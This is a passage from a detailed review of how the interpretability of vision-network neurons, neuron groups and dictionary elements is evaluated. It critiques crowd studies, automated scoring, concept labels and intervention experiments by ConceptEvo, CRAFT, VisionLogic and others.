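The 2023 team estimated that testing every neuron in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) had a program do the task instead. It uses DreamSim, a model that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

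For each new photograph q, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating examples, s(q, E+), and to the weakly activating ones, s(q, E−). The difference is

Δ(q) = s(q, E+) − s(q, E−)

If the photograph that really activates the neuron has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, its difference is 0.3. If the other photograph has 0.35 and 0.4, its difference is −0.05. The first number is larger, so the program favours the right photograph. Its probability of being correct is

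p = σ(α(Δ(q+) − Δ(q−)))

where q+ is the strongly activating photograph, q− is the weakly activating one, α sets how confident the program is, and σ again turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The neuron's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. The team adjusted α to human scores for 5% of the neurons tested in 2023 and fitted nothing else.

The program's scores for single neurons correlated with human scores at 0.80. The team estimates that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because human scores based on 30 answers per neuron are noisy. A new experiment gave much stronger evidence than a match with old data. The team first used the program to choose the easiest and hardest neurons in two networks, before anyone had tested them. The 236 participants then did best on the neurons chosen as easiest and worst on those chosen as hardest.

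DreamSim compares photographs and has no list of concepts, yet it predicts which neurons people find easy nearly as well as is possible. People may well be thinking of a concept such as dog faces when they answer, but they can get a high score if the strongly activating photographs simply look like each other and unlike the weakly activating ones.

Because the scoring needed no paid participants, the team could cover more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and better classifiers tended to score lower. InceptionV1, the network used for NeuroCartography's crowd results, scored highest. Those results therefore come from about the most favourable network available, and groups from a newer network might do worse.

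### Random intruders and harder ones

Park and colleagues used random intruders, which are usually easy to spot. For a group in mixed3b, more than nine in ten such intruders come from another layer, because mixed3b has only 480 of the network's 7,000 to 10,000 neurons (estimates of the total differ).

A worker may also spot the intruder because its example patches have no obvious theme, which is true of many neurons. The worker can then reject it without having understood the other five. Chang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by taking each intruder from another topic, and the equivalent here would be to take it from another recognisable group.

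The choice of intruder also limits how specific a conclusion the score can support. Suppose five neurons detect dog faces:

| Intruder | Ideas about the group that would lead a worker to leave it out |
|---|---|
| Bottle caps | Animal, fur, face, dog, dog face |
| Cat faces | Dog, dog face |
| Dog tails | Face, dog face |

A worker who has only noticed fur will reject the bottle caps and get full marks. To show that people recognise dog faces in particular, the researchers would need both cat faces and dog tails as intruders, in separate trials. With random intruders, a high score is good evidence that the five neurons have something visible in common, but poor evidence of how broad the concept is.

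Hard intruders would also test the boundaries the software draws between groups. A program could automatically pick the most similar neuron in the same layer that the software had put in a different group. If workers kept including that neuron, either the two groups should be one or the difference between them isn't visible in example patches. This could happen with a curve detector that has a different orientation, and Olah and colleagues would agree with the workers who included it. So a lower score on hard intruders would not necessarily mean that a method is worse, and two methods could be compared only on intruders of similar difficulty.

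### How readily people see patterns

Workers in the NeuroCartography experiment had a false-positive rate of 30.6% on sets of random neurons. One reason may be that three neurons were enough for a group, and a set of six contains 20 possible trios that could match by coincidence. If each trio has a 2% chance of sharing something that a willing viewer can name, the chance that at least one does is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20), treating the trios as independent.

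Researchers who browse a network for interesting neurons are even more likely to find a coincidence, because they choose from thousands of neurons instead of six. Being able to name a group is therefore weak evidence by itself. A better check would be to ask the person who named the group to predict which new photographs will activate it, but neither group experiment did this.

### Beyond the strongest images

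NeuroCartography and ConceptEvo both describe a neuron by its strongest photographs, at most one in 6,000. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that studies which show people only such images answer half of the question. They reveal whether the images that activate a neuron most show the concept, but not whether images of the concept activate the neuron. (Zhou and colleagues call the first of these precision and Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall, so the terms are best avoided.)

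Imagine 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show dogs. A neuron has an activation of 1 for the 20 that show Maltese dogs and 0 for everything else. All its top photographs show dogs, so the label "dog" looks perfect, although the neuron ignores 80% of dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues measure the fit with the correlation coefficient, calculated over all N images:

ρ = (1/N) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

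Here a_i is the neuron's activation on image i, and c_i is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if not. The μs are averages and the σs are standard deviations. The label "dog" scores only 0.43 for this neuron, while "Maltese dog" scores 1.

Having people label 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would be expensive, at around $600. A small random sample doesn't help much, because most concepts are rare and it may contain no examples. The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate which images show the concept. It then showed people more of the images likely to affect the correlation, but drew a fifth of the sample without regard to these estimates. To correct for the uneven sampling, it counted an image with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth as much.

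The other problem is that about 23% of the workers' judgements on Mechanical Turk were wrong. If 50 images out of 50,000 show a concept, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark 38 or 39 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. The team used Bayes' rule to combine several workers' answers with a starting probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 5%, two yeses from three workers raise it to only 15%, and three yeses raise it to 66%. A majority vote would count both results as a definite yes. Together, the two techniques cut costs by a factor of about 40, to $2.16 for each pair of neuron and explanation.

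The team then compared five methods of explaining neurons, using 100 neurons each from a convolutional network and a transformer. Linear Explanations, which can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, performed best. Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai and colleagues used to group neurons by description, did not beat simpler methods. Neither did MAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments on a neuron. The team attributes this to both methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific.

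Linear Explanations had two advantages in this comparison. It was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations, which is what the test measures. It also learns from SigLIP's predictions about which images show a concept, and the main results used SigLIP to set the starting probabilities. When the team gave every image the same starting probability, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over the simpler CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

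The best average correlation was about 0.2, so a typical explanation accounts for around 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation. This could mean that the explanations are poor or that the neurons have no simple explanation. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises the same problem for language models, where most tests also score a written explanation rather than the unit itself.

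Researchers disagree about how much the weaker activations matter. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* accepts that the extreme activations give a good approximation for many purposes, but argues that they miss information carried at intermediate levels. *SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which studied directions linked to a concept, argues that only the tail of the activations contains a reliable signal. Both could be right, because a strong response may be a dependable sign of a dog while weaker responses to other things still affect what later layers do. In that case, the images that activate the neuron most strongly would be fine for detecting dogs but would give a misleading account of the neuron.

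### Testing labels on fresh images

One can also test a label by collecting new images with and without the concept and checking which ones activate the neuron. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tested labels this way for 64 neurons near the end of a scene classifier. The labels came from concept induction, a method that takes images that activate a neuron strongly and images that barely activate it, then searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that separates the two groups.

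The researchers searched Google Images for each label. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", responded to 99% of the skyscraper images but also to 55% of the others. Several neurons had related labels, so the researchers checked how often they all responded to the same image:

| Neurons that must all respond | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99% | 55% |
| 22 and 54 | 97% | 47% |
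| 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% |

Four neurons together are a much better sign of a skyscraper than neuron 22 alone, which is a good argument for studying groups. Measuring this also gives a way to score a group without relying on whether its example patches look alike.

Dalal and colleagues read too much into a neuron's "error margin", the percentage of images without the labelled concept that still activate it. For neuron 62, labelled "buffet", the margin is 12.4% when they count only responses above a fifth of the neuron's maximum. They conclude that such a response wrongly signals a buffet in at most about 12.4% of cases, but that share depends on how common buffets are. If 100 of 10,000 images show one, the neuron responds to at most about 84 of those and about 1,225 of the rest, so roughly 94% of its signals would be wrong.

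To check the margins on other images, the researchers had crowd workers complete the labels of 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a set of scenes with labelled objects. The rate was significantly lower than on the Google images for 72 of 132 combinations of concept and threshold, but the buffet neuron's rate rose to 25.8%.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the labelling with another network and another set of scenes. It counted a label as confirmed if the neuron responded to at least 80% of new images of its concept, and 32 of 64 neurons passed. Of these, 29 also responded significantly more strongly to those images than to images of other concepts. But 18 of the 32 responded to more than half of the images retrieved for other labels. The "fence" neuron responded to 99% of fence images and 78% of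 the others, so its response is very weak evidence that an image contains a fence. The "crosswalk" neuron was the most selective, responding to 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of the others.

### Do two people with similar names mean the same concept?

The label-agreement scores in the two group experiments measure how close people's words are in meaning, which is only loosely related to whether they saw the same pattern. "Dog face" and "dog tail" are similar phrases for different parts of an animal. Two people could also describe the same patches as "wheel" and "round thing", which are less similar.

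An average similarity can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten people look at a group of neurons that respond to both cats and cars, and five write "cat" while five write "car". The 20 pairs of identical names have a similarity of 1, and the 25 mixed pairs have a similarity of perhaps 0.3, about the baseline in the NeuroCartography experiment. The average is 0.61, slightly above the 0.59 for that experiment's hand-picked groups, even though people are evenly split between two concepts. The spread of similarities would show this split, but neither team reports it.

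A more direct test would have one participant name a group of images and another, who has never seen the group, use the name to mark matching images in a new, mixed set. If people mark the same images for "wheel" and "round thing", the difference in wording doesn't matter for those images. If they also mark clocks and plates for "round thing", the two names describe different concepts, and the network's activations can show which one fits better. It would still be hard to separate "dog snout" from "dog head" this way, because ordinary photographs rarely show one without the other.

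## Do other automatically found units read more clearly than neurons?

A program can also find concepts by clustering pieces of photographs, or by learning directions in a layer's activations that each combine many neurons. Neither method has to assign a whole neuron, such as number 55, to either cats or cars. People seem to find the resulting units easier to read than single neurons. But the user studies compared these units with single neurons, with hand-labelled images, or with nothing, and none compared them with groups of neurons.

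### Clusters of image pieces

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a program that explains one class at a time. To explain "police van", it takes 50 photographs of police vans and cuts up each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Large pieces tend to hold objects or their parts, and small ones hold textures and colours. ACE runs all of the roughly 7,250 pieces through Inception-V3, a later version of InceptionV1, and records the activations in one of its later layers. It then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters with k-means, the algorithm that ConceptEvo uses for neurons.

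ACE keeps only the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each cluster. It also drops clusters whose pieces come from just a few photographs, because a type of grass that appears behind one van has little to do with police vans in general.

To test the clusters, the researchers asked 30 people to find the intruder in sets of six images. Fifteen sets used ACE's concepts, and fifteen used concepts from Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled objects, parts and textures. Participants found the intruder in 99% of the ACE sets and 97% of the Broden sets.

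The software scored slightly higher on average than the human labels, which works out to about 3 mistakes in 450 answers for ACE and about 12 for Broden. A single set that nine of the 30 people got wrong would account for the difference. Both scores are also too close to 100% for the test to separate a good method from a better one.

The hand-labelled concepts here are also quite different from hand-picked neuron groups, because people defined them by looking at photographs, without considering what any network responds to. A label such as "chair" covers chairs of every shape, while ACE discards the pieces that least resemble the rest of their cluster, so its examples may look more alike than a fair sample of a human category would.

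In another test, participants saw four pieces from one ACE cluster and four random pieces from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head", so they differed mainly over how broad the concept was, much as the bird annotators did.

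ACE also splits concepts that people would keep together. It found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean. Ghorbani and colleagues don't know whether the network treats these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged the clusters. The same doubt applies to NeuroCartography's curve detectors.

The researchers tested whether the network could recognize a class from these pieces alone. They pasted examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified these images correctly more than 80% of the time. For instance, it classified scattered pieces of zebra skin as "zebra".

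### Splitting one neuron into several directions

ACE doesn't identify which neurons detect a concept. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) start from a single neuron and look for the separate patterns in its response.

The researchers take the 100 photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. For each photograph, they record the average activation of every neuron in the layer they studied, which gives a list of 2,048 numbers. If the neuron responds to two unrelated things, the lists fall into two clusters, because the other neurons respond differently to each. A program averages the lists in each cluster and scales the result to a standard length. The researchers call the resulting direction a concept vector.

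Neuron 35 in a late layer of Inception-V3, for example, responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the program found a direction for each. It discarded a third cluster, three photographs of net-like patterns, as too small. For neuron 5, it found one direction for peacocks and another for vans. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, and whether scuba divers get their own direction depends on how different the user requires two clusters to be.

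The researchers drew concepts for their user study from the first eight neurons in the layer, so that they couldn't pick their favourites. Eight participants, three of them experts, each answered four intruder questions, and all 32 answers were correct. However, the intruder and the other images generally came from different directions of the same neuron, which can make the intruder easy to spot. For example, if the neuron responds to both apples and sports scenes, the question could show an apple among football pitches.

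Four questions also cover very few concepts. Even if a quarter of the method's concepts were confusing, a random choice of four would miss all the confusing ones about 32% of the time. Asking more people the same four questions wouldn't reduce that chance.

Participants also agreed with a suggested label in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The one objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". Accepting a label is much easier than coming up with the same one independently, so this figure isn't comparable with the 56% for ACE.

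O'Mahony and colleagues didn't show participants the neurons' own top photographs, so we can't tell from their user study whether the concept vectors are easier to read than the neurons. They calculated that the activations in a cluster lie closer to its concept vector than to the neuron's own direction, but this is almost guaranteed because the concept vector is the average of those activations.

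### Learned blends against single neurons

Colin and colleagues put both kinds of unit in front of people. They used matrix factorisation, which learns a dictionary by splitting one table of numbers into two smaller ones. The large table, A, has a row for each image and a column for each neuron. None of its values is negative, because the researchers chose layers in which the network sets negative values to zero. The method looks for two tables, Z and D, also without negative values, such that

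A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each column of D is a dictionary element, with one weight for every neuron in the layer. Each row of Z lists how much of each element an image contains. The program chooses Z and D to minimize the sum of the squared differences between A and ZDᵀ. The small T means that the program swaps D's rows and columns so that the two tables can be multiplied.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has two elements, a dog element with weights (2, 1, 0) and a car element with weights (0, 1, 2). A photograph with three units of dog and no car has activations of (6, 3, 0), and one with three units of car and no dog has activations of (0, 3, 6). The middle neuron's activation is 3 for both photographs, so dogs and cars can't be distinguished by that neuron alone, but they can be distinguished by the amounts in Z, which are (3, 0) for the first photograph and (0, 3) for the second.

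The researchers preferred this method to sparse autoencoders partly because an autoencoder can learn elements with negative weights. Such an element points towards combinations of activations that the layer can never produce. They also considered factorisation more stable. Three of them had helped develop the version they used, CRAFT, so they were partly testing their own method.

#### Pairing each neuron with an element

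To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched each neuron with one element. They chose 80 neurons from ResNet50, spread over 43 layers, and 80 from VGG16, spread over 11. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly and learned a dictionary of ten elements from the layer's activations. They then picked the element that was most often the strongest across those photographs.

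The researchers considered two other rules for choosing dictionary elements. Choosing at random might pick an element that captured only noise, which would bias the comparison against the dictionary. Choosing the element that mattered most to the network's predictions would bias it against the neurons, which had not been chosen for their importance. The elements they ended up using affected the network's output about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

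The pairing rule limits what the experiment can show. If 180 of a neuron's 300 top photographs show cats and 120 show cars, the rule will probably pick a cat element. Participants then judge the cat element but not the car element. The experiment therefore tests whether the main pattern in a neuron's response is easier to read once the program has separated it from the rest, not whether all ten elements are readable or whether a dictionary for the entire layer would be.

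#### Three experiments

The researchers recruited 481 people online. Each person did Borowski and colleagues' two-image task for either neurons or dictionary elements, but not both. After attention checks, 133, 130 and 129 people remained in the three experiments, 392 in all. The published total of 16,835 responses equals 481 × 35, so it apparently includes responses from people who failed the checks. At 35 responses each, the remaining 392 would have given 13,720.

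| Experiment | Network | Dictionary elements | Neurons | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 83.5% (±1.4) | 78.8% (±1.5) | 4.7 |
| II, with matched subjects | ResNet50 | 85.1% (±1.4) | 76.2% (±1.6) | 8.9 |
| III, with matched subjects | VGG16 | 81.5% (±1.5) | 77.1% (±1.6) | 4.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and they are larger than the raw scores suggest because some correct answers were lucky guesses. Participants in Experiment II knew the answer on about 70% of trials with dictionary elements and 52% with neurons, after correcting for guessing.

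### The semantic shortcut

The "matched subjects" in the table correct for a flaw that Colin and colleagues found in the task. In one trial of Experiment I, the weakly activating photographs showed monkeys, so a participant could reject the monkey among the two new photographs. The participant didn't need to know what the strongly activating photographs had in common, which was much harder to say.

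For Experiments II and III, the researchers made the two sets of examples similar in subject. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the photographs that strongly activated a unit, then searched the 400 that activated it least for nine with the same labels. If a neuron responded to fish scales, for example, the ideal contrast would be photographs of fish without visible scales. When there weren't enough matches, they broadened the categories up to four times using WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. This gave matches for all but one unit, which they left out.

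With the control, the neurons' score fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, but the dictionary elements' score rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. The rise is unexpected, since the control removes a way of getting the right answer, but it is small enough to be chance. Matching the subjects may also make a clear pattern easier to find, because the two sets of examples then have fewer other differences.

The difference between elements and neurons grew by 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the four scores are independent. This suggests the shortcut helped neurons more than elements, so earlier studies with this task may have made neurons look somewhat more readable than they are.

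The researchers looked through the trials and concluded that the control had only partly worked. A neuron for fish scales will respond strongly to fish and weakly to dogs, so there may be few fish among the photographs it responds to least. Broadening the category could then produce a poor match, such as fish with dogs because both are animals. The remaining shortcut could raise the scores for both kinds of unit. It would bias the comparison only if it helped one kind more, which the experiments can't rule out.

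### Depth, spread and the choice of network

Dictionary elements had a greater advantage over neurons in deeper layers. Scores for elements rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. The correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Hand-sorting also gets harder in deeper layers, so dictionaries may help most in the layers where people have the most trouble with neurons.

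Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each element spreads over the neurons in its layer. For an element d in a layer of p neurons, the score is

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. An element that uses a single neuron scores 1, and one that uses all the neurons equally scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

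In a layer of 512 neurons, an equal blend of about 195 neurons would score 0.40. An equal blend of five, the number workers saw from each group in the NeuroCartography experiment, would score 0.94. Real dictionary elements weight some neurons much more than others, so a smaller number may account for most of an element. Still, a typical element is much more spread out than a small neuron group, and the two methods probably find rather different things.

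The kind of unit also affected which network looked easier to read. ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 when people judged dictionary elements (85.1% against 81.5%), but there was no significant difference when they judged neurons. The researchers attribute this to ResNet50 spreading its patterns over more neurons, which puts it at a disadvantage when people see one neuron at a time. Rankings of networks by their neurons, including the one that InceptionV1 leads, might therefore change if people judged dictionary elements instead, but two networks are too few to say how often this would happen.

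### Ratings of large dictionaries

More recent dictionaries have thousands of elements and cover a whole layer. In the two studies below, researchers tested their own methods by asking people for ratings, which have no right or wrong answers.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the network's predictions have to go through the autoencoder's dictionary elements. The network also uses B-cos layers, which let the researchers trace an element's activation back exactly to the pixels responsible and show the result as a heat map.

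In one user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten photographs that activated each unit most strongly and rated how interpretable and consistent the unit was, from 1 to 5. The researchers drew 200 dictionary elements at random, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 neurons from a B-cos network as a baseline. Volunteers found the elements far more interpretable than the neurons in both layers.

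This is useful evidence because the units were chosen at random and compared with neurons, and it agrees with the two-image experiments. But ratings are a weaker measure than the two-image task, which at least requires a correct prediction about a new photograph. Someone who sees dogs in all ten photographs can give a 5 even if the unit detects fur. The neurons also came from an unusual type of network, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary networks.

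The researchers also tested whether the heat maps helped by showing some volunteers the same elements without them. On average, the heat maps raised the ratings, by about half a point in the early layer. The rating for an element that detects upward-facing curves rose by 2.5 points. These gains are probably overestimates, because only about four people rated each version and the published comparison covers elements that had averaged 2.5 or less without heat maps. Some of those averages will have been low by chance, so new raters would have scored those elements higher even without heat maps.

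A score computed with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, predicted the ratings fairly well. The score measures how similar the highlighted regions are across photographs. For late-layer units, its ranking correlated positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 volunteers. This fits the DreamSim result for the two-image task.

#### A dictionary for a vision transformer

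*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), by the four FaCT researchers and a fifth colleague, studied a vision transformer, which neither neuron-group experiment had done. The researchers learned 8,192 dictionary elements from the image half of CLIP and asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the consistency of 908 of them, again from 1 to 5. Workers saw five photographs for each element, with the relevant regions highlighted. The sample included both common and rare elements, and the researchers aimed for five ratings per element.

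Workers rated more than half of the elements as mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of ratings were 3 or higher. Elements that were active less often received slightly higher ratings. The researchers expected this, because a general concept covers more varied photographs.

The workers also rated 92 random sets, whose images came from unrelated elements. The researchers excluded anyone who gave one of these sets more than 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random, which left 152 people. The filter probably didn't inflate the scores of the real elements, since it removed generous raters. But it also removed every high rating of a random set, so the CFM ratings can't provide a baseline for how often people see a concept in unrelated images.

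Workers didn't rate any neurons or rival dictionaries either. Wittenmayer and colleagues compared CFM with other methods using only computed scores and a language model as judge. The workers' ratings are good evidence that many elements of a transformer's dictionary look coherent to people, but not that they look more coherent than its neurons.

Other workers named the elements in one or two words. Their names were closer in meaning to the software's labels than to randomly drawn ones. This comparison tests the software's labels but doesn't measure whether people agreed with each other.

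CFM also links broad elements to narrower ones, such as "turtle" to "turtle shell", when the broad one is usually active wherever the narrow one is. In a third task, workers rated most of these pairs as mostly or fully related. With such links, a program could show three kinds of ocean separately and still group them under "ocean", which would avoid some disagreements about how finely to divide a concept.

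### Groups, neurons and dictionary elements in one test

These scores cannot be ranked against the neuron groups' AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90, because the tasks differ. ACE's 99% is the share of intruders that people found in sets of image pieces. The 85.1% for dictionary elements is the share of correct choices between two photographs, and CFM's results are opinion ratings on a five-point scale.

Even the same task can give different scores in different studies. Dictionary elements scored 83.5% in Experiment I, but Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier reported about 83% for neurons from the same type of network, a figure Colin and colleagues read from a published graph. Comparing these two scores would suggest that dictionary elements have no advantage over neurons, although the advantage was clear when one experiment tested both.

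The missing experiment would compare hand-picked groups, automated groups and dictionary elements from the same layer, with single neurons as a baseline. The two-image task would work for all of them, since it needs only one number per photograph. For a group, that number could be the average activation of its neurons, with each neuron's activations first scaled to the same range. NeuroCartography's task wouldn't work, because a dictionary element has no separate members for people to select. The researchers would also need to match the subjects of the example photographs, as in Experiments II and III.

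The result is hard to predict because averaging might give groups some of the same benefit as a dictionary. Suppose five neurons respond to cats with a strength of 1, and one of them responds equally strongly to cars. That neuron's top photographs include both cats and cars. The group's average is 1 for cats and 0.2 for cars, so its top photographs would show cats. But averaging can't recover a pattern that no neuron in the layer detects, such as the curves that Gorton found in the gaps between the known curve detectors. For patterns like those, dictionary elements should have a clear advantage.

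## Are the discovered concepts real?

Researchers who call a concept "real" can mean that people recognise the pattern, that the unit (a neuron, group or dictionary element) responds to this pattern and little else, that the network uses the unit, or that other training runs, networks or methods find the same concept. A unit can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, the "fishing" neurons in the satellite network had a description that is easy to picture, but the network was just as accurate without them.

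| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a user study can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise the pattern | Different people pick out the same members or images | All of it |
| The unit responds to the pattern and little else | Activations on images with and without the pattern | Labels for the images |
| The network uses the unit | Changing the unit's activation changes the output | A test of whether the concept helps people predict the output |
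| The unit recurs | A search for it in other runs, networks or methods | A check that the matched units look alike to people |

The crowd experiments on neuron groups mainly support the claim about recognition. ConceptEvo's AUC of 0.86 for groups drawn from several networks adds some evidence of recurrence. The experiments provide little evidence about selectivity or use.

### Undoing what neurons learned

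The ConceptEvo study included an intervention as well as a crowd test. Park and colleagues wanted to know which changes during training matter for recognising a class. They compared a network at two stages and scored each neuron's change on each photograph of the class:

S = ∇h(Z) · ΔZ

Z is the layer's activation maps at the earlier stage, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those maps into a score for the class. ΔZ is the change in one neuron's map between the two stages, with zeros for all the other neurons. If S is positive, a small step in the direction the neuron's map later changed would raise the class score. The neuron's importance is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive. In VGG16, one neuron went from detecting orange circles to detecting hands, and this change had an importance of 0.92 for the class "bow tie".

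This measure does not account for the size of the effect, so a change that raises the score very slightly on 92% of photographs ranks above one that raises it a lot on 60%.

To test the ranking, the researchers undid changes by replacing some neurons' activation maps in the later-stage network with those from the earlier stage. If the ranking was right, undoing the important changes would reduce accuracy most. They ran this test on VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, at stages where training accuracy was close to 25%, 50% and 75%.

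Reverting neurons one by one would have taken too long, so they split each layer's neurons into four equal bins by importance. They reverted one bin in one layer at a time, measured accuracy on 128 photographs of one class, and averaged the changes in accuracy over the layers. They did this for 100 randomly chosen classes and repeated the procedure five times with new samples of photographs.

Reverting the most important quarter of neurons lowered accuracy the most. Reverting a random quarter lowered it by an amount between the drops for the second and third most important quarters. Reverting the least important quarter sometimes raised accuracy, perhaps because the reverted changes had helped with other classes but hurt accuracy on this one.

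The random reversals are a useful control, because mixing early and late activations could damage a network whichever neurons the researchers chose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ranking identifies changes the network depends on. It is much weaker evidence about concepts, since neither the ranking nor the reversal uses ConceptEvo's embedding or its groups. In a layer with 512 neurons, one bin holds 128, which may detect dozens of different things. The crowd workers judged clusters of similar neurons, and the researchers did not revert those clusters.

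Reverting a neuron's change is also different from removing the neuron. If a neuron detected wheels at the earlier stage and still does, its map has barely changed, so reverting the map does almost nothing, even if the network relies heavily on that neuron.

### Tying a unit to part of the image

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) links a network's units both to its predictions and to regions of the image. It uses the last set of activations before the final classification step, where each unit adds a known amount to the score of every class.

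For each image, the program ranks the units by how much they add to the predicted class's score, then adds their contributions one unit at a time until that class has the highest score. Suppose the network predicts "husky" and all scores start at zero. The first unit adds 5 points to "husky" and 6 to "wolf", so "wolf" leads. The second adds 3 to "husky" and nothing to "wolf", so "husky" leads 8 to 6 and the program stops at two units. For the typical image, one unit out of 2,048 was enough in ResNet50, while a standard vision transformer needed three and another type of transformer needed seven.

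These units are enough to produce the prediction, but they may not be necessary, because the units left out might have produced the same prediction on their own. The program can also leave out a unit that is often active. In one ConvNeXt class, a unit was active on 93% of the images, but the program selected it for only 9%.

Next, the program looks for the part of the image that activates each selected unit. The unit's threshold is the lowest activation it had on any training image of the class for which the program selected it. The program blurs the region that a heat map marks as most relevant, then blurs larger regions if needed until the unit's activation falls below the threshold. It accepts the first region that brings the activation below the threshold.

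Blurring is an intervention, so this is better evidence than a heat map alone, but the test is fairly easy to pass. For ResNet50, the guided search succeeded for 89.9% of the units tested. When Geng and colleagues instead blurred rectangles of about the same size at random positions, the search still succeeded for 81.4%. The accepted regions were large, typically covering 46% of the image with the guided search and 61% with the random one, and blurring half of a photograph will disturb many units wherever the blur falls.

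The threshold makes the test easier for some units than for others. If the threshold is 2.0, a unit at 2.1 passes after a drop of about 5%, while a unit at 6.0 has to lose two thirds of its activation. The test also doesn't require the predicted class to change, so it shows that a region supports a unit, but not that blurring the region would change the network's decision.

### Can people use the concepts to predict the network?

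Geng and colleagues also ran a user study that comes closer than the crowd experiments on neuron groups to testing whether people can use the concepts. Participants studied example images together with the network's predictions and, in most conditions, an explanation. They then predicted the network's output for new images without an explanation. Someone who has learned a pattern unrelated to the network's behaviour should do no better than someone who saw no explanations.

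Of 531 people recruited online, 465 passed the screening. Each scenario involved two similar animals and a different difficulty: a biased network (husky or wolf), a cue that untrained people tend to miss (otter or beaver), and cases where the network fails (kit fox or red fox). The table gives average accuracy relative to participants who saw no explanation:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
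|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saliency maps (control) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic raised average accuracy from about 68% to 85%, significantly more than any other condition. For otters and beavers, it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT. People without explanations were already right 89% of the time on this pair, which left little room for improvement, and only 18 people saw VisionLogic's explanations. No method helped with the foxes.

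In the earlier intruder test by Ghorbani and colleagues, people found the odd one out in 99% of ACE's sets. Yet in the study by Geng and colleagues, ACE's concepts barely helped people predict what the network would do. The two studies used different networks and images, and Geng and colleagues were testing their own method against ACE. They also showed all three methods' concepts as boxes on the image, which may suit some methods better than others. Even so, ACE's results are the clearest reason not to treat a high recognition score as evidence that concepts are useful.

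VisionLogic's success in helping people predict a network doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts it finds either. If a network recognises wolves by their surroundings, and those surroundings usually come with a certain kind of light, an explanation that points to the light will also help people predict the network, even if the network ignores the light. To get direct evidence, researchers have to change the unit or the image, or calculate the unit's effect on the output, as Colin and colleagues did for dictionary elements.

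### Do the same neurons appear in other networks?

If two networks that learned separately contain matching neurons, those neurons are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for such matches in eight vision models, some that classify or describe images and others that generate them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images and ran these through the other models. To compare two neurons from different models, they resized the activation maps to the same grid and calculated the correlation across all positions and images. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five best matches.

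The researchers typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands and fish, but also contours, shading and skin tone. That is few for models with thousands of neurons each. Because the researchers matched concepts without labels, they could find patterns that don't correspond to any named object.

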